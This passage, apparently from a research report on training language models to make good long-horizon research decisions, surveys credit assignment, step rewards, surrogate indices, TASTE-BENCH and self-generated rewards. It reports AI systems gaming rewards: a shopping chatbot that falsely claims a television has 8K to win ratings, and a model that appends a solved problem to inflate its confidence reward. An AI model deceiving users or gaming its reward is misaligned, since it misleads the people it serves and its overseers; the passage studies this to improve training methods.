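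More recent work has addressed narrower questions. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) tried to learn only when to start the drug vasopressin. Their rule would have started it in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, those whose treatment agreed with the rule were less likely to die. A narrower question leaves fewer decisions on which treatment and rule must agree, but an unrecorded difference between patients could still explain the result. A hospital cannot treat the same patient again to try the other option, as a software agent sometimes can by returning to a saved point. It would have to assign patients at random to the rule or to ordinary care to find out whether the rule saves lives.

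## Tracing a late outcome back to an early decision

A research project involves many decisions, but the funder usually records only how the whole project turned out. A project can succeed despite a bad decision in its first month, or start well and fail because of later mistakes. To train judgement from such results, a trainer has to work out which decisions caused them, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

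### One decision among forty

Suppose a project consists of 40 independent decisions, each equally likely to be good or bad, and its final score is the number of good ones. Decision 30 is whether to repeat a surprising measurement before building on it. Choosing well adds one point to the score, but the other 39 decisions also vary between projects, and together they typically move the score about three points above or below its average.

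A trainer can estimate the effect of decision 30 by comparing the average score of projects where that decision was good with the average of projects where it was bad. If a project has T decisions, the difference reaches twice its standard error after about 4(T − 1) projects, half of each kind.

| Decisions in each project | Decisions acting as noise | Projects needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 36 |
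| 40 | 39 | 156 |
| 100 | 99 | 396 |

The number of projects needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of decisions. A pass-or-fail result increases it further. If the funder records only whether at least 20 of the 40 decisions were good, choosing well at decision 30 raises the chance of success from 50% to 62.5%, and detecting that difference takes about 250 projects.

Basic GRPO gives every decision in an attempt the same credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, gives the example of coding agents that average about 64 turns per task. A turn is one response from the model and the reply from its tools. If the task fails because of a wrong command at turn 3, training penalises dozens of sensible later commands just as much. Agents trained this way sometimes start repeating themselves, because the signal is too noisy to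 distinguish useful actions from redundant ones.

Software agents allow a better comparison. A trainer can save the state of the project just before decision 30, then finish the project several times with each choice. The first 29 decisions are identical in all the runs, so they add no noise. Only the ten decisions after decision 30 still vary, which reduces the number of runs needed from 156 to 40. This method helps least with the earliest decisions. Comparing the choices at decision 1 still takes 156 runs because there are no earlier decisions to hold fixed. The method therefore doesn't help with choosing which project to fund, since that choice comes before all the others.

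Zhang proves that such comparisons are right on average if every run restarts from the same state and continues under the same conditions. Restoring the text of a conversation may not restore the same state, because a file or web page may have changed since.

Without a restored state, the log may not even show whether a decision helped or hurt. In an example adapted from Zhang, an agent runs an extra test only when it detects a warning sign that the log doesn't record, and every project succeeds. The test may have rescued the projects with the warning sign, or it may have done nothing for them and would have ruined the others. The log would look the same in both cases. Medical records have the same problem when doctors act on cues they don't record.

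### Estimating progress along the way

Game-playing programs deal with late results by learning a value function, which the temporal-difference update described earlier uses to carry credit backwards. A related method called RUDDER trains a model to predict the final result from the part of a run that has happened so far. It then credits each step with the change in the prediction:

cₜ = R̂(first t steps) − R̂(first t − 1 steps)

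where R̂ is the predicted result. Suppose the odd-result project starts with a predicted 40% chance of success. The prediction rises to 45% when the team hires an experienced technician and to 70% when a pilot experiment replicates, then falls to 60% when a student leaves. The project succeeds. The credits are +5, +25 and −10 points, and the remaining 40 points go to the last stage.

These credits always add up to the difference between the result and the first prediction, but they can go to the wrong step. If hiring the technician saved the project but the predictor hadn't learned how much technicians matter, most of the credit will go to the last stage, when the benefit became visible. The predictor has to learn good judgement from finished projects before it can assign credit early.

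*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole run with comparisons of single steps, so it needs no learned predictor. The balance between the two at each step depends on how low a probability the model assigned to its own response. *From Outcomes to Steps* (October 2026) still described turning a final result into reliable credit for intermediate actions as a central challenge, particularly for decisions far from the end.

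### Rewards for single steps

Another remedy is to have someone score each step, which researchers call process supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives the usual argument for it, which is that step scores show where a solution went wrong and can catch a mistake in a solution that still reaches the right answer.

The best-known experiment is in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). They had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, then trained a reward model to predict whether each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities. Five steps with probabilities of 0.95 give a score of 0.77, and changing one of them to 0.2 lowers it to 0.16. The highest-scoring of many attempts at each problem was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics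 exam questions, this method chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labels with a version of the branching comparison. They took a solution up to a given step, had a model finish it eight times, and checked the answers. The step's label can be the share of the eight answers that are correct, or 1 if any of them is. They used the second, which is lenient. If each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering from a mistaken step, at least one of the eight will reach the right answer 57% of the time, and the step will count as good.

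The step scores still improved reinforcement learning. These are the results for a model with seven billion parameters:

| Training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Reward for the whole solution | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Reward for each step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

By 2026, researchers had become wary of using learned step scores as the main reward. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model can exploit systematic errors in the scorer without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that for agents, unlike in mathematics, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so step labels have to be estimated from eventual outcomes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids step labels by rewarding a model for correctly judging whether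 a solution succeeds, on the theory that this will also teach the model to check the steps.

Step labels also capture correctness better than taste. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to mark ambiguous steps as neutral, including poor suggestions that were technically valid. Most bad research decisions are similarly valid but poor. A checker could find no error in building the dataset for the well-known problem, even if it turned out to waste three years.

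### Short-term measures of long-term results

Economists have a way of estimating long-term effects early, called the surrogate index. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) describes the version proposed by Athey and colleagues. Old records show how short-term measures S and background facts X relate to the long-term result Y. From these, a researcher estimates

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

the average long-term result for cases with those measures. In a new experiment, the researcher collects only the short-term measures and uses μ in place of the result.

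Suppose the funder's files show that 70% of projects succeed after three years if their pilot replicates in the first year, and 20% succeed if it doesn't. The funder assigns half of its new projects at random to receive extra mentoring. Pilots replicate in 60% of the mentored projects and 50% of the others. The index therefore predicts a success rate of 50% for the mentored projects (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%) and 45% for the others. This gives the funder an estimate of mentoring's effect, 5 percentage points, after one year instead of three.

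This works only under the surrogacy assumption, which is that once S and X are known, the treatment gives no further information about the long-term result. The assumption fails if mentors help a team get pilots to replicate by steering it towards safe experiments, because those replications are a weaker sign of long-term success than earlier ones were. The relation between short-term and long-term results must also be the same in the new projects as in the old ones.

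Hidden common causes also break the assumption. Strong teams may both replicate their pilots and succeed later, so replication looks more helpful in the old records than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that when there are hidden common causes, a treatment can improve the short-term measure while worsening the long-term result, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

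The index worked well in a test in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), which compared its estimates of a treatment's effect with estimates based on the revenue a business received over 18 months. After the first month, the two were indistinguishable. But a policy optimised directly for revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo, so weighting short-term measures by what they predict worked better than maximising them. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, calls the simplest kind of index an "autosurrogate", which uses a measure's early value to estimate its later value. Tong and colleagues did something similar when they used 18-month citation counts as a sign of lifetime impact.

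Using the index as a reward is riskier than using it to evaluate a single treatment, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the score. A model rewarded for replicated pilots could learn to propose pilots that are bound to replicate, in which case the 70% in the funder's files would no longer apply.

### Showing raters the consequences

Simulation can also provide an early view of the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to human feedback, mainly using the example of a chatbot that advises shoppers. Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which models have it. If she rates the conversation as soon as it ends, her rating depends on how well she expects the purchase to turn out, so the chatbot can earn a higher rating by falsely telling her that a television has 8K.

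Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, delays the rating until a model has simulated the shopper's decision and its consequence, so the rater can see whether the television met the shopper's needs. In training, a language model played both the shopper and the rater. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
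|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product that doesn't meet her requirement. If the product does meet it, the utility is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid. Shoppers who used the first chatbot would have done better, on average, to buy nothing, though their immediate ratings did not show this.

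According to Liang and colleagues, even an inaccurate simulation can help. Its predictions don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading her. But consistent errors would still matter. For example, if the simulator always overrated expensive televisions, the chatbot would learn to recommend them.

The consequence was easy to simulate in these experiments because a table listed each product's features. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages would need more elaborate simulations. A reviewer could likewise read a simulated final report before rating a proposal, but writing a realistic report would require knowing how the research was likely to turn out.

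### Finding forks in finished work

Software agents leave detailed records and often attempt the same task several times. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) used such records to test and train judgement about single decisions. It defines an agent's taste as its ability to make good long-horizon decisions. Its benchmark, TASTE-BENCH, is unrelated to the TASTE benchmark of research proposals mentioned earlier.

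Each question presents a "decision fork", a point in an agent's work where it could go in either of two directions. The model being tested sees the task, the work so far and a short description of each direction, and has to choose the one that led to a better result.

One task was to repair a damaged language model. Someone had corrupted the table of numbers that represents its vocabulary, which raised its error score from about 2.55 to 10.5. The agent noticed that the numbers were unusually small. It could retrain the table or search for a factor to scale the numbers back up. Retraining lowered the score to 7.38, while the best scaling factor lowered it only to 10.15.

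Pan and colleagues found forks in two ways. A parallel fork comes from two attempts at the same task that took different directions at a comparable point, where one attempt was more successful than the other. A detour fork comes from a single attempt in which the agent took one direction, ran into a failure and recovered by taking another. The records covered 2,677 attempts at 517 software engineering tasks and 1,132 attempts at 47 AI research tasks.

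GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the attempts and proposed forks. It had to reject a fork if the better direction was obvious beforehand, or if a crash or luck explained the result. Four other language models then judged the questions. They first saw only the descriptions of the two directions. If all four chose correctly, the researchers dropped the question, since its wording probably gave the answer away. The judges then read the complete record, and the researchers kept a question only if all four agreed with its label.

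| Stage | Forks remaining |
|---|---|
| Proposed | 4,657 |
| Passed GPT-5.6 Sol's own checks | 1,809 |
| Not answerable from the wording alone | 729 |
| All four judges agreed with the label | 502 |

The labels usually rest on one attempt in each direction, which is little evidence about a single decision. If a trainer finished the 40-decision project once with each choice at decision 30, the better choice would win only about 70% of the time, leaving ties aside. The filters are supposed to remove results caused by something other than the decision. But in the final check, the judges saw each direction's score and had to say which produced the better outcome, so their agreement is weak evidence that the decision caused the difference.

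Two people also reviewed 100 questions, including 30 that the filters had rejected. After seeing what happened, they expressed a clear preference in 172 of their 200 judgements, and 170 of those preferences matched the labels. The other 28 judgements expressed no clear preference, an answer the reviewers could give if they thought the choice didn't explain the result.

### Choosing before the evidence arrives

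GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of 14 models, with an order-consistent accuracy of 59.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy depended heavily on when the deciding evidence appeared. GPT-5.5, given the correct answers, labelled each question by how far ahead someone would need to see for its answer to be clearly justified.

| Where the deciding evidence appears | Questions | Average accuracy of the 14 models |
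|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is already visible | 158 | 62.3% |
| Hints so far are enough | 219 | 42.9% |
| The next step reveals it | 56 | 31.5% |
| Only later work reveals it | 69 | 21.0% |

Part of this fall may be circular, because if GPT-5.5 could see a decisive fact in the work so far, other language models probably could too. The bottom row is also hard to interpret, because the models may lack the foresight of an experienced engineer or the result may have been unpredictable. The benchmark labels a direction by what happened, so a sensible gamble that failed counts as the wrong choice. Comparing the models with people would help separate these explanations. The two reviewers chose a direction before seeing the outcome, but Pan and colleagues report only how the reviewers' later judgements compared with the labels.

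Longer reasoning did not help. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gained 2.2 points, which is within the range of chance. Both models reasoned longest about the questions in the bottom row, where they did worst. This is what one would expect if the models lack knowledge of how such decisions usually turn out, which they can't work out from the task alone.

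### Learning from a version of itself that knows the result

Pan and colleagues then tried to train this judgement with a method adapted from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities for each word. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt.

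In the original method, the model attempts a problem and receives feedback in words, such as an error message. It then reads its own attempt again with the feedback in front of it and assigns new probabilities to the words. The advantage of each possible next word is

A = log [π(word | question, feedback, text so far) / π(word | question, text so far)]

Suppose a model is asked for a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n. It writes a range ending in "n + 1" and gets the feedback "Don't include n". If the model gave the "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 before seeing the feedback and 0.3 after, the advantage for the "+ 1" is log(0.3 / 0.9), or −1.10. Words that the feedback doesn't affect get an advantage of about zero, whereas GRPO would give every word the same penalty.

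Hübotter and colleagues prove that training the student to match the teacher in this way is a policy gradient method with these advantages, so it counts as reinforcement learning. On recent programming problems, an eight-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy with this method, compared with 41.2% with GRPO. However, the quality of the advantages depends on how well the teacher can use the feedback. Smaller models gained less, and one with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than it did with GRPO.

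For TASTE-BENCH, the extra information was the direction that had succeeded. Pan and colleagues used the privileged teacher to change the student's parameters, whereas Fan and colleagues had used one to rewrite a student's instructions. Teacher and student both started as Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The teacher saw the answer and wrote out its reasoning for choosing it. The student saw only the question and learned to give each word of that reasoning the same probability as the teacher did. In a short final stage, the student was trained to give the correct answer after its own reasoning.

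In this version, the teacher writes the text because the student would rarely produce the words on which the two differ. The policy gradient result applies only to text that the student writes, so this training is distillation and not reward maximisation, which would score the student's choices and reinforce the better ones.

The researchers split the 390 software engineering questions into two halves with no tasks in common. They trained one student on each half and tested it on the other.

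| Measure on held-out questions | Guessing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in both presentation orders | 25% | 30.0% | 47.9% |
| Average over the two orders | 50% | 42.7% | 62.4% |
| One choice based on both orders combined | 50% | 53.1% | 73.6% |

The student improved by about 20 points even when the researchers combined its two answers into one (bottom row), which shows that it learned more than to answer consistently. It was still well behind the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 56.9% on the first measure.

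The student may also have learned a pattern in how the questions were made. About two-thirds of them were detours, in which the agent went on to take the wrong direction. A student could score well on those by recommending whatever the agent seemed least likely to do next, without knowing which direction was better. The two halves also drew on the same software projects, so the student could have learned habits specific to those projects.

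The teacher chose the successful direction in 638 of the 639 pieces of reasoning the researchers kept, as one would expect of a model that had seen the answer. If a direction succeeded by luck, the teacher would still produce a plausible argument for it, and the student would learn that argument. A funder that used this method on its old projects would train a model on explanations that make each success seem inevitable.

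### Giving the judgement to another agent

In a final experiment, Pan and colleagues tested whether better choices led to more finished tasks. They used 41 software tasks, containing 98 forks, that the student had not trained on. The student chose a direction at each fork and was right 77 times. A separate agent, running the original Qwen3.6-27B, received these choices as written advice before it started work.

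| Advice given to the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
| The student's choice at each fork | 33.7% |
| The correct choice at each fork | 39.0% |

The student's advice produced most of the improvement that perfect advice did. But the researchers had found these forks in earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks, so the advice told the agent where those attempts had gone wrong and described one direction that had worked and one that hadn't. An agent starting an unfamiliar task would have to notice for itself that it had reached an important decision.

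The advice also included general instructions to run the tests, read the output and fix any failures before submitting. The agent without advice did not get these instructions, so they may account for some of the gain. The experiment had no group that received the same notes with the untrained model's choices, or with deliberately wrong ones, which would have shown how much the student's judgement contributed.

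The filters limit how far the result applies to a funder. They removed almost nine in ten of the proposed forks, including those where the record didn't clearly show which direction was better. The student therefore trained and advised only on decisions with a clear answer in hindsight, and the choice between the dataset and the odd result may never have one.

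## Judgement the model already has

Before anyone trains a language model on research proposals, it has learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including reviews, referee reports and arguments about which projects wasted money. This stage, called pretraining, may have given the model much of the writers' tacit judgement. If so, later training would only need to bring that judgement out, and a few hundred results might be enough.

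In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) start from the hypothesis that pretrained models already represent concepts such as truthfulness and helpfulness, so later training shouldn't have to teach much about them. Scientific Judge fits this view, since it was right about most pairs of papers before any training on citation counts. But the models that Gong and colleagues tested had not learned in pretraining where management journals draw the lines between tiers.

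### Adding ability or bringing it out

Researchers have studied a similar question in mathematics and programming, where they can check the answers. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k, as in this invented example with two problems.

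| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning improved the first-attempt results of several Qwen and Llama models, but the original models caught up with and then overtook the trained ones within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made correct solutions easier to find without adding new ones. Distillation from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

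A model can pass this test through lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition often used in these studies, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution contained valid reasoning.

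*ProRL* (2025), which introduced a method for unusually long training runs, disputes the general conclusion. It argues that models gain little only in subjects they already know well, and that long training can add a good deal elsewhere. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ProRL's models with the model they started from, allowing thousands of attempts on most questions. These are the results for the second ProRL model.

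| Who solved the question at least once | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only the trained model | 9 | 39 |
| Only the original model | 62 | 113 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 |

Most of the newly solved questions were outside mathematics, as ProRL's researchers would expect, but the losses outnumbered the gains in both columns. Some losses may have been lucky guesses that the trained model no longer made. The counts also don't measure how useful the training was. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the original model, though both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

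A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so whether a solution counts as new depends on how many attempts the researcher allows. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning produces solutions the original model lacked by improving the simple steps that make them up. A model that gets each step of a ten-step proof right half the time will complete the proof about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it will complete the proof 35% of the time, which a researcher could describe as either ten sharper skills or one new ability.

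Experiments in 2026 give mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning only draws out abilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, and the original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, another 2,000 training steps after progress had apparently stopped raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the grading ignored format. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can also enable a model to solve problems that the original model never solved.

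Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in a solution training makes a difference. Reinforcement learning had raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and brought accuracy to 18.4%. Evidently the original model could write most of a solution itself if the trained model made a few of the choices. Those choices resemble tacit judgement, and the original model did not make them well by itself. Accuracy reached only 14.7% when Zhang and colleagues kept the trained model's usual opening word but used the original model's first choices wherever the models later disagreed.

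Pass@k is a weak measure of judgement when the model is choosing between two proposals, because a model that guesses at random will pick the better one at least once in two attempts 75% of the time. The funder needs the model to choose well on the first attempt, which is what reinforcement learning improves most reliably. But training still needs a reward that favours the better choices, and several methods are meant to get one from the model itself.

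### Rewarding agreement with the majority

One such reward comes from a vote among the model's own answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 responses to each question and uses the most common answer as the label. A response earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO trains the model on these rewards. Because the method needs no answer key, it can train a model on the same questions that will later test it, which Zuo and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning.

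The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 MATH problems. It fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA-Diamond, the science benchmark. Voting can help because it removes inconsistency, as Goldberg's formulas did. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the vote will nearly always be right. The votes can also improve as the model does, and the trained models became more accurate than the original model's votes.

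On AIME, however, only 37% of the labels were right at the start of training, although 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues explain that the wrong answers were scattered, so most did not match the wrong label and correctly received 0. They think this is why training still worked. But the accuracy of the rewards is misleading here, because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose the right answer is 408, and the model answers 398 twice and gives six other wrong numbers once each. The vote makes 398 the label, so six of the eight rewards are correct. A perfect checker would have given all eight answers 0, and the model would have learned nothing. The vote instead gives each 398 an advantage of 1.73, which trains the model to repeat the mistake.

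*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can gain a larger share of the vote with each round. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the majority may reflect a systematic bias, and that voting discards correct minority answers. Researchers still lack a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable, according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If a model picked the more famous laboratory in 60% of its verdicts, training on the majority vote would push it towards picking that laboratory every time.

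### Rewarding confidence

Voting needs answers that can match, which two research proposals never will. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, instead reward a response for how confident the model was while writing it. Their method, Intuitor, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from treating every token as equally likely:

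certainty = −(1/V) Σ log(V pⱼ)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and pⱼ is the probability of token j. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a certainty of 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.43, while 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. GRPO then uses the average certainty over the whole response as the reward.

Zhao and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 7,500 MATH problems without their answers. Its accuracy on test problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for GRPO with the correct answers.

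A model can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. When a frozen copy of the original model computed the certainty, the policy learned after about 100 steps to add an already-solved problem to the end of its answer, which raised its reward while its accuracy collapsed. Computing the certainty with the current policy instead prevented this in these experiments. The method also depends on the model being more certain when it is right, but a model, like a human expert, could be just as certain of a consistent mistake.

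### Labels that fit together

Wen and colleagues' method, Internal Coherence Maximization, chooses labels for a whole set of examples at once. It needs the unlabelled examples, a pretrained model and a simple rule about which labels contradict each other. For pairs of proposals, the rule might be that A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The method then searches for the labels with the highest score

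U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, I counts the contradictions and α sets the balance between the two terms. To compute each probability, the model sees the other examples with their labels and predicts the missing one. If ten labels follow an idea that the model recognises, it might predict each with 90% confidence, which gives a sum of −1.1. Ten arbitrary labels that it could only guess would give −6.9. The penalty for contradictions matters because calling every claim true would also make the labels easy to predict.

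The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps any change that raises the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, so it can recover from early mistakes. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the finished labels.

| Task | Accuracy with the method's labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
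| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label for each pair) |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

The blog task suggests that pretraining can give a model tacit judgement that people lack, since five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time.

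In a larger test at Anthropic, a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 comparisons between responses. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with the company's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so the test doesn't show whether people would have liked the two equally.

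Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make the method fail, in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem involves the sun. It would also fail to learn a reviewer's private preference for odd results, unless most people who write about research share that preference. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which gives a common theory for this method and several others, calls the process semi-supervised. Nobody labels the new examples, but the pretraining text already contains much human judgement.

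### Paying judges for predicting one another

Peer prediction rewards a judge whose report helps to predict another judge's report, without checking either against the truth. In a simple version, a judge who reports x earns

log [P(y | x) / P(y)]

where y is the other judge's report. Suppose two reviewers each call 30% of proposals promising, but when the first does so, the second agrees 60% of the time. If both call a proposal promising, the first reviewer earns log(0.6 / 0.3), or 0.69. If only she does, she earns log(0.4 / 0.7), or −0.56. Her reports earn 0.09 per proposal on average. A reviewer who called every proposal promising would earn nothing, because her reports would not change anyone's prediction.

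*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used this idea to score answers from Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the only expert. Larger models received higher scores across 85 subject areas, and scores tended to be higher in areas where the answers were more accurate, so a small model could help evaluate much stronger ones. But training ordinary Llama models with the scores as the reward hardly changed them, so the paper is better evidence that peer prediction can evaluate models than that it can train them.

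Reviewers can earn even more by sharing a bias. Suppose 30% of proposals come from famous laboratories, and both reviewers call only those promising. Each can then predict the other's judgement perfectly, and their average reward rises from 0.09 to 0.61. Two copies of a language model would not have to agree on this in advance, because they learned their biases from the same text.

Voting, confidence and consistency share a weakness, since none of them compares the model's judgement with anything outside the model. In the informal note quoted earlier, anruigu imagines a model that writes memes and a judge that develops along with it. Absurdity and random combinations of words are easy to produce and score consistently, so the two would settle on memes that score well but people don't find funny.

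### When the reward did not cause the gain

Even if a model improves under one of these rewards, the reward may not have taught it anything. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards are uncorrelated with what the model does, so the policy gradient alone should produce no systematic change. The researchers traced the gain to GRPO's limit on the size of updates, which can reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. Before training, this model reasoned in computer code in 65% of its answers, which suited the problems, and after training it did so in over 90%. Llama models often gained nothing from such rewards, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments random rewards made training collapse.

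Learning to answer in the expected form can also raise a score. Before training, Zhao and colleagues' smallest model mostly responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Its score on school mathematics rose from 0.2% to 71.1% after it was trained on its own confidence. The same problem may have affected the voting experiments, where one model got 25.9% of the easiest MATH problems right but 36.3% of the medium ones, so something other than mathematical difficulty was lowering its score. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right.

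Zhang and colleagues recovered part of the gain from reinforcement learning without training the model. Their trained model usually began its solutions with "Alright". Forcing the original model to begin with the same word raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is about 35% of the improvement from training. A funder testing one of these rewards should therefore also train a model on random rewards and try a better prompt, to see how much each achieves alone.

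### From checkable tasks to taste

If pretraining has already supplied some judgement, training on mathematics might bring it out as a side effect. Zhao and colleagues tested how far such training carries over by training the same three-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems with two different rewards, then evaluating it on other tasks.

| Test | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for confidence |
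|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Predicting a program's output | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |
| Questions on many academic subjects | 37.7% | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| Open-ended requests (wins according to an LLM judge) | 3.7% | 6.9% | 7.1% |

Some of the benefit transferred, but how much depended on the reward and the task. The open-ended requests come closest to a test of judgement, because GPT-4.1 judged which of two responses was better, though part of the gain there may come from the model learning to follow instructions. Zuo and colleagues also found that training with votes on one benchmark improved results on others, but those too had known answers. None of these experiments tested whether training on mathematics makes a model better at choosing research projects. The citation judge's training did transfer from one field to another, but it consisted of comparing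 papers, not solving equations.

Some laboratories already claim progress on tasks that no program can check, including Anthropic with its self-labelled assistant and Meta with its model for writing sections of papers. Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher who worked on *Unsupervised Elicitation*, is more cautious. In his 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that "we haven't really made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks", although his team's research on supervising advanced models concentrated on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has labels don't benefit from reasoning. This agrees with the TASTE-BENCH finding that longer reasoning did not help. If training on mathematics mainly teaches a model to reason for longer, it may not help much with such tasks.

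Leike thinks that automated alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, could end up "bottlenecked by fuzzy tasks like applying research taste". But he suggests that researchers could get around this by training models on examples of good research taste, letting them try many ideas and keep the interesting findings, or having them repeat the most interesting experiments many times. He adds that decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time.

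That last point is weaker than it sounds, because a funder may spend an afternoon choosing a project that takes three years, and a bad choice wastes those years. Trying many ideas works best when experiments are cheap, as they often are in software, and someone still has to recognise which findings are interesting. A reader commenting under the post raises another problem. Human research groups make different mistakes and criticise one another's work, but automated researchers built from one model, or a few similar ones, would tend to make the same mistakes and overlook them.

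## Training hard against an imperfect judge

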